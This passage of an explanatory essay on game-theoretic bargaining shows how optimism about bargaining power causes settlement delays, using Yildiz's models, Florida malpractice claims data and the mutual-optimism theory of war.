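| 4 | 1.458 | Wait | 1.458 |
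| 5 | 1.312 | Wait | 1.312 |
| 6 | 1.181 | Wait | 1.181 |
| 7 | 1.063 | Wait | 1.063 |
| 8 | 0.957 | Agree | 1.043 |
| 9 | 0.939 | Agree | 1.061 |
| 10 | 0.955 | Agree | 1.045 |

In the last round a refusal would leave both with nothing, so the proposer takes the whole dollar. Both expect to be the proposer, which makes S equal to 2. One round earlier, each expects that waiting will bring a dollar worth 90 cents now, so a deal would have to give them $1.80 in total. The amount needed falls with each earlier round, but it stays above a dollar for another five rounds. In a seven-round game, Ana and Ben therefore refuse every offer until the last round, when the dollar is worth only 53 cents.

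With eight rounds they settle at once. Each is still certain of taking everything in the last round, but a dollar seven rounds away is worth only 48 cents now. The first proposer offers 48 cents and keeps 52, and the other accepts. In longer games S moves up and down around 1.053 and never again rises above 1.111, the level at which they would start to wait.

Milder optimism causes a shorter delay. If each player thought they had a 75 per cent chance of proposing in every round, S would be 1.5, 1.35, 1.215 and 1.094, counting back from the last round. In a four-round game, the players would then agree only in the final round, and the delay would cost 27 per cent of the dollar. In a five-round game, they would agree immediately.

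### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for any discount factor, and the level of optimism can vary from round to round as long as it stays at or above zero for enough rounds. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that a stretch of waiting cannot last long. S is never more than 2, and it is multiplied by δ with each step back through a stretch of waiting. After a limited number of steps back, S must be 1/δ or less, and the players would agree in the round before that one. The waiting therefore always ends before the dollar loses half its value, which means it lasts at most six rounds when δ is 0.9.

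The second step is to show that once S falls to 1/δ or less, working backward, it stays there in every earlier round, so the players do not return to waiting. When S first falls to 1/δ or less, it is still above 1, because it was above 1/δ one round later. Now suppose that S(t + 1) is between 1 and 1/δ. The gain from agreeing in round t is 1 − δS(t + 1), which is between 0 and 1 − δ. Since y is between 0 and 1, S(t) is between 1 and 2 − δ. But 2 − δ is at most 1/δ, so S(t) is in the same range as S(t + 1), and the same argument applies to every earlier round. With δ at 0.9, the range runs from 1 to 1.111, and S cannot rise above 1.1.

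Intuitively, Ben's optimism lowers what Ana can gain by waiting. She expects to propose tomorrow, but she knows that Ben will still be optimistic then, so she will have to offer him a lot to get him to agree. Ben reasons the same way about her.

The result depends on optimism lasting. If Ana and Ben are very optimistic about the next round but know that their optimism will then disappear, they may wait for that round just as they would wait for a final one. Yildiz shows that the players still agree at once if optimism declines gradually, so that for a long enough stretch of rounds y never drops by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next. When δ is 0.9, this limit is about 0.11. The end of the talks also counts as a drop, because a round that never takes place has the same effect as one in which neither player expects to propose and y is −1. In the seven-round game, y in effect falls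 from 1 to −1 after the last round.

The theorem also assumes that the players learn nothing about later rounds from seeing who proposes in earlier ones. In one of Yildiz's counterexamples, each player at first expects to propose more often than the other, and both believe that the first to propose twice in a row will have the advantage from then on. If they are patient, they refuse every offer until someone proposes twice in a row, and there is no limit on how long that might take. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) shows more generally that learning can cause long delays.

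### Optimism about other things

Ana's optimism about her share of a future deal has limited effect because she needs Ben's consent to that deal, but she doesn't need his consent for a fallback she can take alone. Suppose each is sure of receiving an outside offer of 60 cents in the next round and sure that the other will receive nothing. Waiting is then worth at least 54 cents to each after discounting. A deal would need at least $1.08, and they have only a dollar to divide, so they wait however many rounds remain. Similarly, a plaintiff who wins at trial collects without the defendant's agreement. The theorem therefore does not overturn the one-shot model when the parties disagree about the fallback itself.

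Even optimism about an outside offer need not cause delay if only one side can get such an offer. Suppose Ana is sure she will have an outside offer in every round and Ben is sure she never will. These beliefs can delay a deal in a short game, but in a long one either they agree in the first round or Ana leaves.

Disagreement about whether the talks will survive never causes delay in Yildiz's model, even in a short game. If Ana thinks a refusal has a 5 per cent chance of ending the talks and Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent, she behaves like the more patient player. They still agree at once if they have the same beliefs about who will propose, because players who differ only in patience have no reason to wait.

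Optimism can even speed up a deal. Yildiz describes an example by Alberto Galasso in which a firm wants to open a factory in one of two neighbouring cities and first makes an offer to one of them. The factory is worth 1 to its host and, say, 0.8 to the neighbour, which gets some of the benefits without making any concessions. If the talks fail, the firm may approach either city in a second and final round. The first city thinks that if the firm came back, it would have an even chance of making the offer, so it expects to gain 0.5 from hosting. With δ at 0.9, the city waits if it thinks the firm has a 50 per cent chance of coming back, but settles now if it puts that chance at 80 per cent, because it then has less hope of benefiting from a factory next door.

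Yildiz uses the theorem to question whether self-serving bias alone can explain bargaining failure. Negotiators who see the bias only in others should stay optimistic and know that their opponents will too, and in his game such negotiators agree immediately. He argues that anyone who blames optimism for a delay must also explain what the parties are waiting for, though he does not deny that optimism delays real agreements.

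### Waiting for the deadline

Often they are waiting for a deadline. Unions and employers settle just before a strike, and litigants settle on the courthouse steps. In 2011 American party leaders agreed to raise the limit on government debt on July 31, three days before the Treasury would have defaulted. Economists call this the *deadline effect*, and the seven-round game reproduces it. In the last round the whole dollar depends on who proposes, so optimism about proposing becomes optimism about the whole dollar. With k rounds still to go before the last one, this is enough to make the players wait if their level of optimism about the last round exceeds

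(1 − δᵏ)/δᵏ.

With δ at 0.9, the threshold is 0.11 one round before the last and 0.88 six rounds before it.

*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) points out that this explanation works only if everyone knows exactly when the talks will end. When each proposer is chosen at random, having power in one round does not help predict who will have it later. A proposer gains only what would be lost by one more round of delay, which is tiny if the players can make offers every few minutes. The exception is a final round known in advance, because refusing an offer then loses the whole dollar. But a court may rule on any day, and the Treasury cannot predict exactly when it will run out of money. With an uncertain deadline, the delay in the 2003 game disappears as the rounds get shorter.

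Simsek and Yildiz therefore assume that bargaining power lasts until some important event, such as a scandal or an election, changes it. Both sides know who has the power now and how often such events happen, but each expects the next event to favour its own side. Suppose they are considering whether to wait a little longer for a particular date. They will do so if

λyk > r.

Here λ is the number of events they expect per year, y is their optimism about the outcome of an event, and r is the yearly cost of delay as a share of the pie. The remaining term, k, measures how strongly a party's power on that date will affect its share of the deal. It depends on how long power lasts compared with how urgently the parties need to settle. If the date marks the start of a period in which a deadline could arrive at any time, at an average rate of α per year, then

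k = ρ/(ρ + 1 + y), where ρ = (r + α)/λ.

Suppose that delay costs 10 per cent a year, that one important event happens every two years on average, and that y is 0.5. Without a deadline, k is about 0.12. Waiting seems to bring in only 3 per cent a year, less than it costs, so the parties settle at once. Now suppose that from next January the talks could end on any day, and would last another year on average. This raises k in January to about 0.59, because neither side can then expect its power to change much before the talks end. Waiting for January seems to bring in 15 per cent a year, more than it costs, so the parties will refuse to settle during roughly the 17 months before January. This delay can cost them 13 per cent of the pie.

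In this model, a more certain deadline or greater optimism makes the delay longer. The delay is shorter if power rarely changes before the deadline period, because the two sides have less to be optimistic about. The loss can reach y/(1 + y) of the pie, which is half when y is 1.

An upcoming election has a similar effect. Each party expects to win, and the winner's power will last for years, so both prefer to negotiate afterwards. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew's count of important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed 25 per cent fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. The pattern fits their model, but politicians may also avoid deals that could affect the vote. The model implies longer delays when the sitting president cannot run again, because the election is then more open. The American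 data fit this prediction, but there are too few elections for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Why both sides would prefer another plan

The delay in the seven-round game is wasteful even by the players' own beliefs, unlike a trial in the one-shot model. Ana and Ben each value waiting for the last round at 53 cents. If they instead agreed to give the whole dollar to whoever proposes in round two, each would value that agreement at 90 cents, because each is certain of being the proposer.

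They cannot make this agreement because the game allows them to propose only an immediate split of the dollar. Without a binding contract, the player who lost the draw in round two would refuse to hand over the dollar and wait for round seven. Litigants in the one-shot model face no such waste, because they disagree only about the verdict and a trial already lets them bet on it.

Contracts that allow such bets can remove the delay. Yıldız (2002), in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, considers two people who dislike risk and own assets that will pay out on a fixed date. They disagree about how much the assets will pay, and news arrives gradually. If they can sign any contract they like, including bets on the points they disagree about, they can always settle immediately on a deal that no other contract could improve for both, and under fairly mild conditions they always will. If they can only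 trade shares in the assets for goods, they may wait. He concludes that earlier explanations of delay relied on the unstated assumption that the parties could not bet with each other. That assumption is often reasonable, since it would be hard to write an enforceable contract about who will have more bargaining power next month.

Ana and Ben also know in round one that they will not settle until round seven. With private information, delay is usually only a possibility, because some opponents would settle immediately.

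### Three or more players

*Waiting to settle* (Ali 2006) extends the game to larger groups in which everyone must accept the proposal. The formula for S stays the same, but y can now be larger. If every player is certain of being the proposer, y is 1 with two players and 2 with three.

This matters because of how S behaves as one works back from the end. The formula for rounds with agreement has a resting point,

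S* = (1 + y)/(1 + δy),

where S would stay the same from one round to the next. If S is away from this point, going back one round moves it to the other side and multiplies the distance by δy. With two players, δy is always less than 1, so S settles down and the players agree in every early round. With three or more, δy can exceed 1. The swings then grow until S is too large for a deal, and a stretch of waiting begins.

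In Ali's example, each of three players is certain of proposing in all five rounds, and δ is 0.57. The proposer in round five would take the whole dollar, so nobody settles in round four. In round three, waiting until round five would shrink the dollar so much that each player would accept 32 cents, which leaves the proposer 35. A player in round two therefore values waiting at 20 cents, and the proposer can keep 60. Everyone expects to be that proposer, so in round one each player demands 34 cents. These demands total $1.03, so the players wait for round two and lose 43 per cent of the dollar.

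With 51 rounds, the same players would disagree in the first round, agree in the second, disagree in the third, and keep alternating almost until the end. Ali compares the rounds with agreement to the "ripe moments" that people sometimes describe in real disputes. A round is ripe because the players cannot agree in the next one, which makes everyone willing to accept a small share. But this makes proposing in that round so profitable that nobody will settle in the round before.

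Such cycles require so much optimism that the players' estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to more than 2, when accurate estimates would add up to 1. The losses can still be large. In one of Ali's simulations, seven players each believe they have a 90 per cent chance of proposing in every round, and δ is 0.8. In a 52-round game they wait for three rounds and lose 49 per cent of the dollar.

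Majority voting makes delay less likely. If a player refuses a deal, the next proposer may build a majority without her, so she accepts less now. Under a simple majority rule, δy must exceed roughly 2, instead of 1, before a long game can begin with disagreement.

### What happens when offers are frequent

The cycles matter less when the players can make offers more often. In a long game, Ali's limit on the share of the dollar that they can lose is

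y(1 − δ)/(1 + y − δy).

For three players who are each certain of proposing, this is 17 per cent when δ is 0.9 but only 2 per cent when δ is 0.99. If the next round is a minute away, a player who gets to propose can claim only what would be lost by a minute's delay, so nobody will wait long for the chance.

Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, finds the same pattern for two players when the amount they are dividing can change. Suppose Ana and Ben have 66 cents to divide, with a 20 per cent chance in each round that it will grow to a dollar and stay there. With δ at 0.9, a single owner would take the 66 cents, because waiting for the dollar is worth only 64. But if Ana and Ben are both certain of proposing once the dollar arrives, each expects about 53 cents of it. The values they place on waiting add up to 68 cents, so they refuse to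 divide the 66. As rounds become shorter, the proposer's advantage shrinks, and in the limit Ana and Ben wait only when a single owner would.

Some kinds of delay persist even when offers are frequent. Li and Wong (2009) study two players who expect a third party to arrive at some random time and start paying one of them every round until they reach a deal. Each thinks he is more likely to receive the payments than the other player believes. If this optimism is strong but will not last long, they wait until they find out who gets the money. The loss from delay remains substantial even when the players are extremely patient. Like the parties in Simsek and Yildiz's model, they are waiting for a lasting change in their positions, which is worth much more than a single turn to propose.

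### If the players do not know each other's beliefs

The immediate agreement theorem assumes that the players' beliefs are common knowledge. Yildiz made this assumption to separate the effect of different priors from that of private information, and he expects delays to return without it. A player's share rises with her optimism, because she can credibly refuse more offers. If Ben cannot see what Ana believes, she has a reason to act more confident than she is, and she may have to turn down good offers to convince him.

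Delay can also occur when nobody is pretending. In Yildiz's example, Ana is certain that she will make every offer. Ben probably agrees, in which case he expects nothing and would accept an offer of zero. But he may be sure that he will propose in round two, though never again. With δ at 0.9, he would then expect to keep 10 cents in round two, so he refuses anything below 9 cents now. Ana can offer 9 cents, which Ben would accept either way, or offer zero and hope that he shares her view. If she is more than 91 per cent sure that he does, she offers zero, and Ben refuses if he expects to propose in round two.

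The model also assumes that the players misjudge their own prospects but predict each other's moves correctly, and these assumptions are in tension. Yildiz raises this objection and answers that the results do not depend on correct predictions. The players can reach the same conclusions by repeatedly ruling out moves that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

The assumption of common knowledge is harder to drop. Yildiz and Jonathan Weinstein showed that for any date and any split of the dollar, there is a situation in which the players are almost sure that they are in Rubinstein's original game, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on. In that situation, however, the only outcome consistent with rational play is to wait until that date and then agree on that split.

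## Malpractice suits in Florida: waiting for the other side to learn

The immediate agreement theorem can fail if Ana and Ben learn about their bargaining power while they bargain. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz points out that people who hold a belief also expect new evidence to support it. If Ana thinks she will make most of the offers, she expects Ben to see this happen, change his mind and settle on her terms. Ben expects the same of her. So each has a reason to wait, even though both know waiting is costly.

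### How the two sides learn

Ana and Ben play the same repeated-offer game, but with no final round. Both think that Ana has some fixed chance of proposing in each round, and neither knows what it is. Suppose that t rounds have passed and Ana has proposed in m of them. Player i then puts the chance that Ana will propose in any later round at

(mᵢ + m)/(t + n).

It is as if each player had watched n rounds before the talks began and remembered Ana proposing in mᵢ of them. A larger n means firmer beliefs, because each new round then counts for less. The level of optimism is the difference between the two players' estimates, which is

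y = D/(t + n),

where D is the initial gap between the two remembered counts.

Suppose n is 10, Ana remembers proposing 8 times, and Ben remembers her proposing once, so D is 7. Ana puts her own chance of proposing at 80 per cent and Ben puts his at 90 per cent, so the level of optimism is 0.7. Ana expects to propose in 8 of the next 10 rounds, which would leave her estimate unchanged and raise Ben's estimate of her chance from 10 to 45 per cent. Ben expects her to propose only once, which would leave his estimate unchanged and cut hers from 80 to 45 per cent. However many times she proposes, their optimism after those ten rounds will be 7/20, or 0.35.

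### A settlement date that both sides know in advance

Optimism, y, depends only on how many rounds have passed, because the formula for it does not include the number of times Ana has proposed. The total that the two players expect to get, which determines whether they can agree, also depends only on how many rounds have passed, so both players can work out at the start when they will settle. Yildiz proves that they refuse every offer before that date and would agree at any time after it.

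Knowing the date does not help Ana and Ben settle sooner, because they disagree about the terms they will reach then. Each player's share will depend on how often he or she has proposed by that date. For any terms they might reach, some split today would be better for both, but they want different splits because they expect different terms.

The date is fixed only because both players hold their beliefs equally firmly, with the same n. If Ana's beliefs were firmer than Ben's, the date could depend on who happened to propose. Learning must also slow down steadily, or there might be times when the players would agree, followed by times when they would not.

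They settle when the other side is no longer learning fast enough to be worth waiting for. The speed of learning is the amount by which optimism falls from one round to the next. In his later survey, which corrects an algebraic mistake in the 2004 paper, Yildiz gives two bounds. The players keep waiting while optimism is falling by at least

2(1 − δ)/δ

per round, and they settle no later than when the fall has slowed to

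(1 − δ)/δ.

With a discount factor of 0.99, these thresholds are about 0.020 and 0.010. In the example, optimism falls by 0.064 in the first round. The drop per round shrinks to the higher threshold after 8.1 rounds and to the lower one after 15.8, so the two sides settle between about round 8 and round 16. Solving the game backwards shows that they wait exactly 12 rounds, by which time the dollar is worth 89 cents.

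Ana and Ben still disagree widely at that point, with optimism at 0.32. Optimism would take 683 rounds to fall to 0.01, a level too low to cause delay in any version of the game. They settle much earlier because each has become too set in their views to be worth persuading. If n were 100 and D were 70, optimism would again start at 0.7, but it would fall by only 0.007 in the first round, and they would agree at once.

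More patient players wait longer but can lose less. With a discount factor of 0.999, Ana and Ben would wait between about 49 and 73 rounds and lose 5 to 7 per cent of the dollar. Yildiz estimates that this kind of delay can use up as much as 17 per cent of the dollar. When offers are frequent, the largest possible loss is between 12 and 22 per cent by his corrected bounds.

Making offers more often does not remove the delay if the evidence takes months to arrive. If optimism starts at 0.7 and halves within a year, and delay costs 10 per cent a year, the two sides may wait up to 20 months to settle. If optimism took seven years to halve, they would settle immediately.

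### The Florida claims

*Learning and Bargaining in Dispute Resolution* (Watanabe, 2005) models medical malpractice disputes in which the two sides can learn how strong the case is. The patient and the doctor's side disagree about the chance that a jury would find the doctor liable. Evidence, such as an expert's testimony, arrives at random times, and each piece favours one side or the other. Both sides update their estimates after each piece, as Ana and Ben do after each round. The patient can sue at any time before the legal deadline, and suing starts a countdown to trial. The two sides may settle after a delay because evidence can arrive in the meantime; otherwise they would either settle on the first day or go to court.

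Florida requires malpractice insurers to report every claim they close, including what they paid, what they spent on lawyers, and when the patient complained, sued and settled. *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem* (Watanabe 2007) describes 5,379 claims against physicians that closed between 1985 and 1999, all involving death or major permanent injury.

| How the claim ended | Share of claims | Average payment (2000 dollars) | Average defence costs (2000 dollars) | Average quarters to resolution |
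|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped without a lawsuit | 14.6% | 0 | 7,330 | 4.8 |
| Dropped after a lawsuit began | 14.0% | 0 | 40,370 | 9.7 |
| Settled without a lawsuit | 8.8% | 314,266 | 9,047 | 3.2 |
| Settled after a lawsuit began | 53.7% | 303,402 | 53,989 | 9.9 |
| Patient won at trial | 2.4% | 541,832 | 127,966 | 14.1 |
| Doctor won at trial | 6.7% | 0 | 83,182 | 12.2 |

More than half of the claims settled only after the patient sued. The average payment was about the same as in claims settled without a lawsuit, but the defence spent $45,000 more and the dispute lasted over a year and a half longer.

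Yildiz reports the estimates from Watanabe's original study, which used Florida cases from the same years. At the start of a dispute, patients on average put their chance of winning at 0.957, while defendants put the patient's chance at 0.298. The level of optimism, which is the gap between these two figures, was about 0.66. The estimated true chance was 0.498, so patients overestimated their chances by 92 per cent and defendants overestimated theirs by 40 per cent. The fitted model gives an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data. This match only modestly supports the theory, because Watanabe chose the model's parameters to fit these cases.

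The estimate for patients looks more robust than the one for defendants. When Watanabe added dropped claims and lawyers' incentives to the model in the 2007 paper, the patients' initial estimate was still 0.955, but the defendants' fell to 0.03. The benchmark is also uncertain. Patients won 127 of the 486 verdicts in the 2007 data, or 26 per cent. If those trials were typical of all claims, the defendants' estimate in the original study was nearly correct.

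The 2007 estimates also imply that both sides hold their beliefs very weakly. A single piece of unfavourable evidence would lower a patient's belief from 0.955 to almost zero. Watanabe suggests this may result from assuming that at most one piece of evidence can arrive each quarter.

### One decisive piece of evidence

*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) uses a simpler model, which assumes that the first piece of evidence reveals how the judge will rule. Such evidence, for example a surveillance tape of a hit-and-run, has a fixed chance of turning up each day. If it favours the plaintiff, the parties immediately settle for an amount S. If it favours the defendant, the plaintiff gets nothing.

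Before the evidence arrives, the parties' estimates of the plaintiff's chance differ by y, so their expectations of the settlement differ by yS. They wait as long as this difference, multiplied by the chance that the evidence arrives in the next day, exceeds their combined cost for that day. Suppose S is 100,000, y is 0.3, and the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a month. Waiting then seems worth 3,000 a month. The parties will wait if a month of litigation costs them 2,000 in total, and settle if it costs them 4,000.

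S changes as the trial approaches because it includes a share of the legal costs that a settlement would save. If the plaintiff is the stronger bargainer, S is highest when the trial is far off and she can claim part of the defendant's large savings. The incentive to wait then weakens over time. Mildly optimistic parties settle immediately or a set number of days before the trial, more optimistic ones settle on the last possible day, and the most optimistic go to court. If the defendant is the stronger bargainer, S rises over time, and the parties either settle at the start or wait until the end unless evidence arrives.

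The model therefore predicts many settlements at the beginning and at the deadline, and fewer in between. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of civil cases in Arizona, in which 70 per cent settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13 per cent on the day itself. One study found that the chance of settling rises at an increasing rate during a case, as the model predicts, but another found that it falls slightly. Some models based on private information also predict many early and late settlements, so this pattern cannot show that optimism is responsible.

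In this model, making the loser pay both sides' legal costs leads to longer delays as well as the extra trials that Shavell predicted. Florida once applied this rule to malpractice suits, and Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that suits the patient did not drop were more likely to go to trial under it. A later study comparing courts with and without the rule found no significant difference in the lawsuits people pursued.

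Courts might reduce delay by changing when evidence arrives. Parties who know they will soon have to exchange documents have a reason to wait. Vasserman and Yildiz show that scheduling this exchange early avoids some of the delay when the plaintiff is the stronger bargainer.

### How settlements can reveal beliefs

Researchers use the settlement inequality to infer the Florida patients' and insurers' beliefs from what they did, since nobody asked them what they expected. Suppose that each year before trial costs the two sides a total of 10 per cent of the award. A pair with one year to wait will fail to settle only if their estimates differ by more than 0.10, and a pair with two years to wait only if they differ by more than 0.20. If 30 per cent of the one-year pairs and 15 per cent of the two-year pairs go to trial, then 15 per cent of pairs differ by more than 0.20 and another 15 per cent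 by between 0.10 and 0.20.

The settlement amounts provide the other half of the answer. If both sides face the same costs and split the savings from settling equally, the settlement equals the award multiplied by the average of their estimates. A settlement of 300,000 in a case with a potential award of 500,000 therefore implies an average estimate of 0.6.

This reasoning works only if the cases with short and long waits are otherwise alike, the awards in tried cases are a good guide to what the settled cases were worth, and the researcher knows how the parties divide the savings.

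Merlo and Tang (2019) developed a more general version of this method. They show that the settlement rate and the distribution of payments are enough to recover both sides' beliefs. They stress in an earlier working paper that this does not require assuming a particular shape for the distribution of beliefs. Florida is a good place to apply the method because, as Merlo and Tang explain, the law requires both sides' lawyers to attend a settlement conference led by court officials. Each conference is a clear occasion on which the two sides either settled or did not.

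*Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (Rice University, 2019) reports that researchers applied the method to malpractice lawsuits in Florida and found that unrealistic expectations made a settlement before trial less likely. When injuries were more severe, patients were more confident of winning and doctors were less confident. The doctors' confidence fell by more than the patients' rose, so the two sides' combined optimism was lower. On its own, this should make severe cases easier to settle. But severe cases also involve larger awards, so legal costs are a smaller share of the stake, which makes them harder to settle.

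Surveys of lawyers provide a more direct check on these estimates. Vasserman and Yildiz describe one by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, who asked American lawyers how likely they were to achieve a minimum goal they had set for a case. Lawyers with at least ten years' experience put the chance at 63 per cent on average, and 55 per cent of them succeeded. The success rate was around 50 per cent at most levels of confidence, from about 20 to 90 per cent, so the more confident lawyers apparently knew little that the others did not.

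The survey supports the idea that lawyers are overconfident, though much less than Watanabe's estimates imply. The experienced lawyers overestimated their chances by 8 percentage points, compared with 46 points for the Florida patients in the original study. The comparison is rough, because the lawyers chose their own goals and worked on many kinds of case, but a difference this large suggests that some of the delay Watanabe's model attributes to optimism may have other causes.

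### Other explanations for the same delays

Private information is one possible cause. *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information* by Sieg (2000) fits a private-information model to malpractice data, which Watanabe notes is the same data set. Farber and White (1991), in *Medical malpractice*, studied claims against a single hospital for which they had a direct measure of the quality of care. Their data fit a model in which patients know little about whether anyone was negligent and sue to find out. Patients drop the case if negligence turns out to be unlikely, and otherwise settle.

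This account could explain why Florida patients who dropped a lawsuit did so an average of 7.4 quarters after filing it. In Watanabe's model also, late withdrawals happen only if new evidence arrives, because a patient with a hopeless case would otherwise give up at the start. The withdrawals are therefore good evidence that patients were learning, but not that doctors were, since a patient may have discovered what the doctor already knew.

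The verdicts are easier to explain with private information than with optimism. Doctors won about three-quarters of the trials, perhaps because they had settled the weaker cases, as in Studdert and Mello's study. Watanabe's model takes the win rate from the verdicts instead of explaining it. The survey of lawyers is evidence of optimism, because people who share a prior and reason correctly should be right on average about their chances. Private information and optimism were probably both present in Florida, but we can't tell from the settlement data alone how much of the delay each caused.

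Lawyers' incentives are another possible cause. A Florida patient's lawyer typically takes a share of any payment, which Watanabe sets at a third, and bears all the legal costs. The lawyer therefore has more reason than the patient to settle early or give up. Watanabe measures how much lawyers put their own interests ahead of the patient's, on a scale from 0 (considering only the patient's) to 1 (considering only their own), and estimates it at 0.81, mainly from how many claims patients' lawyers dropped and when.

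The model predicts that if the patient's side kept the whole payment and took full account of the costs, it would drop 7.4 per cent of claims before suing, instead of 11.3 per cent, and the average dispute would last 8.1 quarters instead of 7.8. Patients' lawyers therefore seem to shorten disputes, so their incentives do not explain the delay.

Defence lawyers usually charge by the hour, so they earn more from a long dispute. Watanabe assumes this has no effect, because malpractice insurers understand the law well enough to make their own decisions. If defence lawyers did prolong some cases, the model would wrongly attribute that delay to optimism.

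### Waiting for a second buyer

The same kind of waiting can happen in a sale. Yildiz notes that someone buying a used car from a friend may let the friend look for other buyers first, hoping this will make the friend's expectations more realistic.

Thanassoulis (2010) models a buyer and a seller who disagree about whether a rival buyer will appear, as often happens when people sell houses. In Yildiz's simplified version, a rival would push the price up until the seller received the entire gain from the sale. The seller thinks a rival probably exists, and the buyer doubts it. The longer nobody comes, the less likely both think it is that there is a rival. The buyer therefore waits for the seller to lose hope, while the seller holds out in case a rival appears.

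They hold out as long as

λ(s − b)V > r.

Here s and b are the probabilities that the seller and the buyer assign to the rival existing, and λ is the rate at which the rival would arrive if it exists. V is the buyer's share of the gain from an immediate sale, and r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of the deal.

Making the seller more confident can end the delay. Suppose they have waited long enough that a rival buyer, if one existed, would have appeared with a probability of 63 per cent, and none has. A seller who was 50 per cent sure at the start that a rival existed would now be 27 per cent sure, but one who was 99 per cent sure would still be 97 per cent sure. A buyer facing the second seller has little to gain by waiting and may give in. Thanassoulis finds that delay requires both optimism and a willingness to learn.

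But the possible arrival of another trader can delay a sale even when both sides agree on how likely it is, so a slow sale does not prove that they disagree. Fuchs and Skrzypacz show this in *Bargaining with Arrival of New Traders* for a seller who does not know how much the buyer is willing to pay.

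## War between states that both expect to win

A state that refuses to settle may have to fight, so its fallback is what it expects to win by force, minus what it expects to lose in the fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1988) that wars usually begin when the two sides in a crisis have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". If each side thinks it is stronger, each demands more than the other will give, and eventually one of them attacks. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) counts this among the most widely accepted explanations of war.

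Suppose two countries, East and West, dispute a territory worth one unit. The winner of a war takes all of it, and fighting costs East c and West d. If East puts its own chance of winning at e, it will not accept less than e − c. If West puts its own chance at w, it will not accept less than w − d. No division satisfies both when

e + w − 1 > c + d.

The left side is the level of optimism, and the condition is the same as for a lawsuit with an award of one unit. If fighting would cost each country 0.1 and each is 65 per cent sure of winning, each demands 0.55, and their demands add up to 1.10. A country may fight even if it thinks it will probably lose. If East is 85 per cent sure of winning and West gives itself a 40 per cent chance, they demand 0.75 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05, still more than one unit.

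### Why rational leaders need a reason to disagree

The political scientist James Fearon objected in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this account does not explain why sensible leaders would hold conflicting estimates. If both governments have the same information and reason correctly, they should agree about who is likely to win, and some division will suit both. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute on global conflict at the University of California, similarly argues that a stronger country should get a better deal, but that its strength does not make war more likely.

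Fearon's answer was that each government has private information about its troops, its plans and its willingness to bear losses. The two governments could in principle share this information and settle. But East gets a better deal if West thinks East is strong, so a weak East has a reason to make the same claims as a strong one. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger. West therefore cannot trust East's claims about its strength, even when they are true.

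### Why a rival's willingness to fight is bad news

Private information explains how two countries could form conflicting estimates. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that it cannot explain why the countries would still hold those estimates when they go to war. Their introductory example is a dice game that works like Milgrom and Stokey's bet between traders.

Alice and Bob each roll a die in secret and can then bet, for a small fee, on having the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree. Bob would refuse with a 1, 2 or 3, so although a 4 looks good enough to bet on, Alice cannot win with it if he agrees. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. Two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so nobody ever bets.

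Suppose East receives a secret report that its troops are excellent. If West is willing to fight, East should conclude that West has probably received a good report as well.

Fey and Ramsay turn this into a general theorem with three main assumptions. The two countries have a common prior. War happens only if both choose it, because either can have a negotiated settlement instead. When a war happens, both know it is happening. The settlement's terms can depend on how strong the countries really are, but not on which of them asked to negotiate.

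The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Aumann's theorem. In every situation where the two countries would fight, East must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from a settlement, or it would negotiate. War must therefore be at least as good for East on average across these situations, and the same is true for West. Both averages come from the same prior, so the two countries' average chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their average shares of a settlement. Both countries can do at least as well from war as from a settlement only if 1 minus their combined costs of fighting is at least 1, which is impossible.

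Fey and Ramsay also illustrate the result with a telephone hotline. If two rational countries both know they are about to fight, at least one of them would rather call the other and make an offer that the other would accept.

### How the hope of a better deal can lead to war

Slantchev and Tarar reply that the theorem assumes either country can prevent a war by choosing to negotiate, a power that real countries lack. Suppose a war would be worth 0.25 to each side, and the available settlement gives West 0.8 and East 0.2. East would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model West can choose to negotiate, and East then has to accept 0.2. Slantchev and Tarar point out in their online appendix (2010) that Saddam Hussein could not stop the invasion of Iraq by declining to fight.

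They also reject the assumption that the countries' actions in the crisis have no effect on the terms of peace. If standing firm never improves the terms, a country has no reason to risk war by doing so. The appendix shows that even a tiny reward for standing firm can change the result. Suppose West gains an extra 0.01 if it stands firm and East backs down, but loses 0.2 if East fights. West will stand firm whenever it thinks the chance that East will fight is below about 5 per cent. Sometimes it will be wrong, and the countries will fight a war that either could have prevented.

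In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, West makes one offer, and East either accepts it or goes to war. East knows whether it is strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance, but West does not. If each side's costs are again 0.1, a strong East will accept no less than 0.6 and a weak East no less than 0.3. West can guarantee peace by offering 0.6, which leaves it with 0.4. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when East is weak but has to fight when East is strong, and that war is worth 0.2 to West. If West thinks both cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.45 on average, which is more than 0.4, so West takes the risk. The plaintiff in Bebchuk's model of lawsuits makes the same kind of gamble.

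More generally, West makes the low offer if it thinks the probability that East is strong is less than

(h − l)/(h − l + c + d),

where h and l are East's chances of winning when it is strong and when it is weak. In the example this threshold is 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar call West optimistic when its estimate is below the threshold, and they call East optimistic when it is strong. With these definitions, war happens if and only if both countries are optimistic.

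Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model. Once East refuses the low offer, West knows that East is strong and would rather offer 0.6 than fight. They argue that war happens only because the model does not allow West to make another offer.

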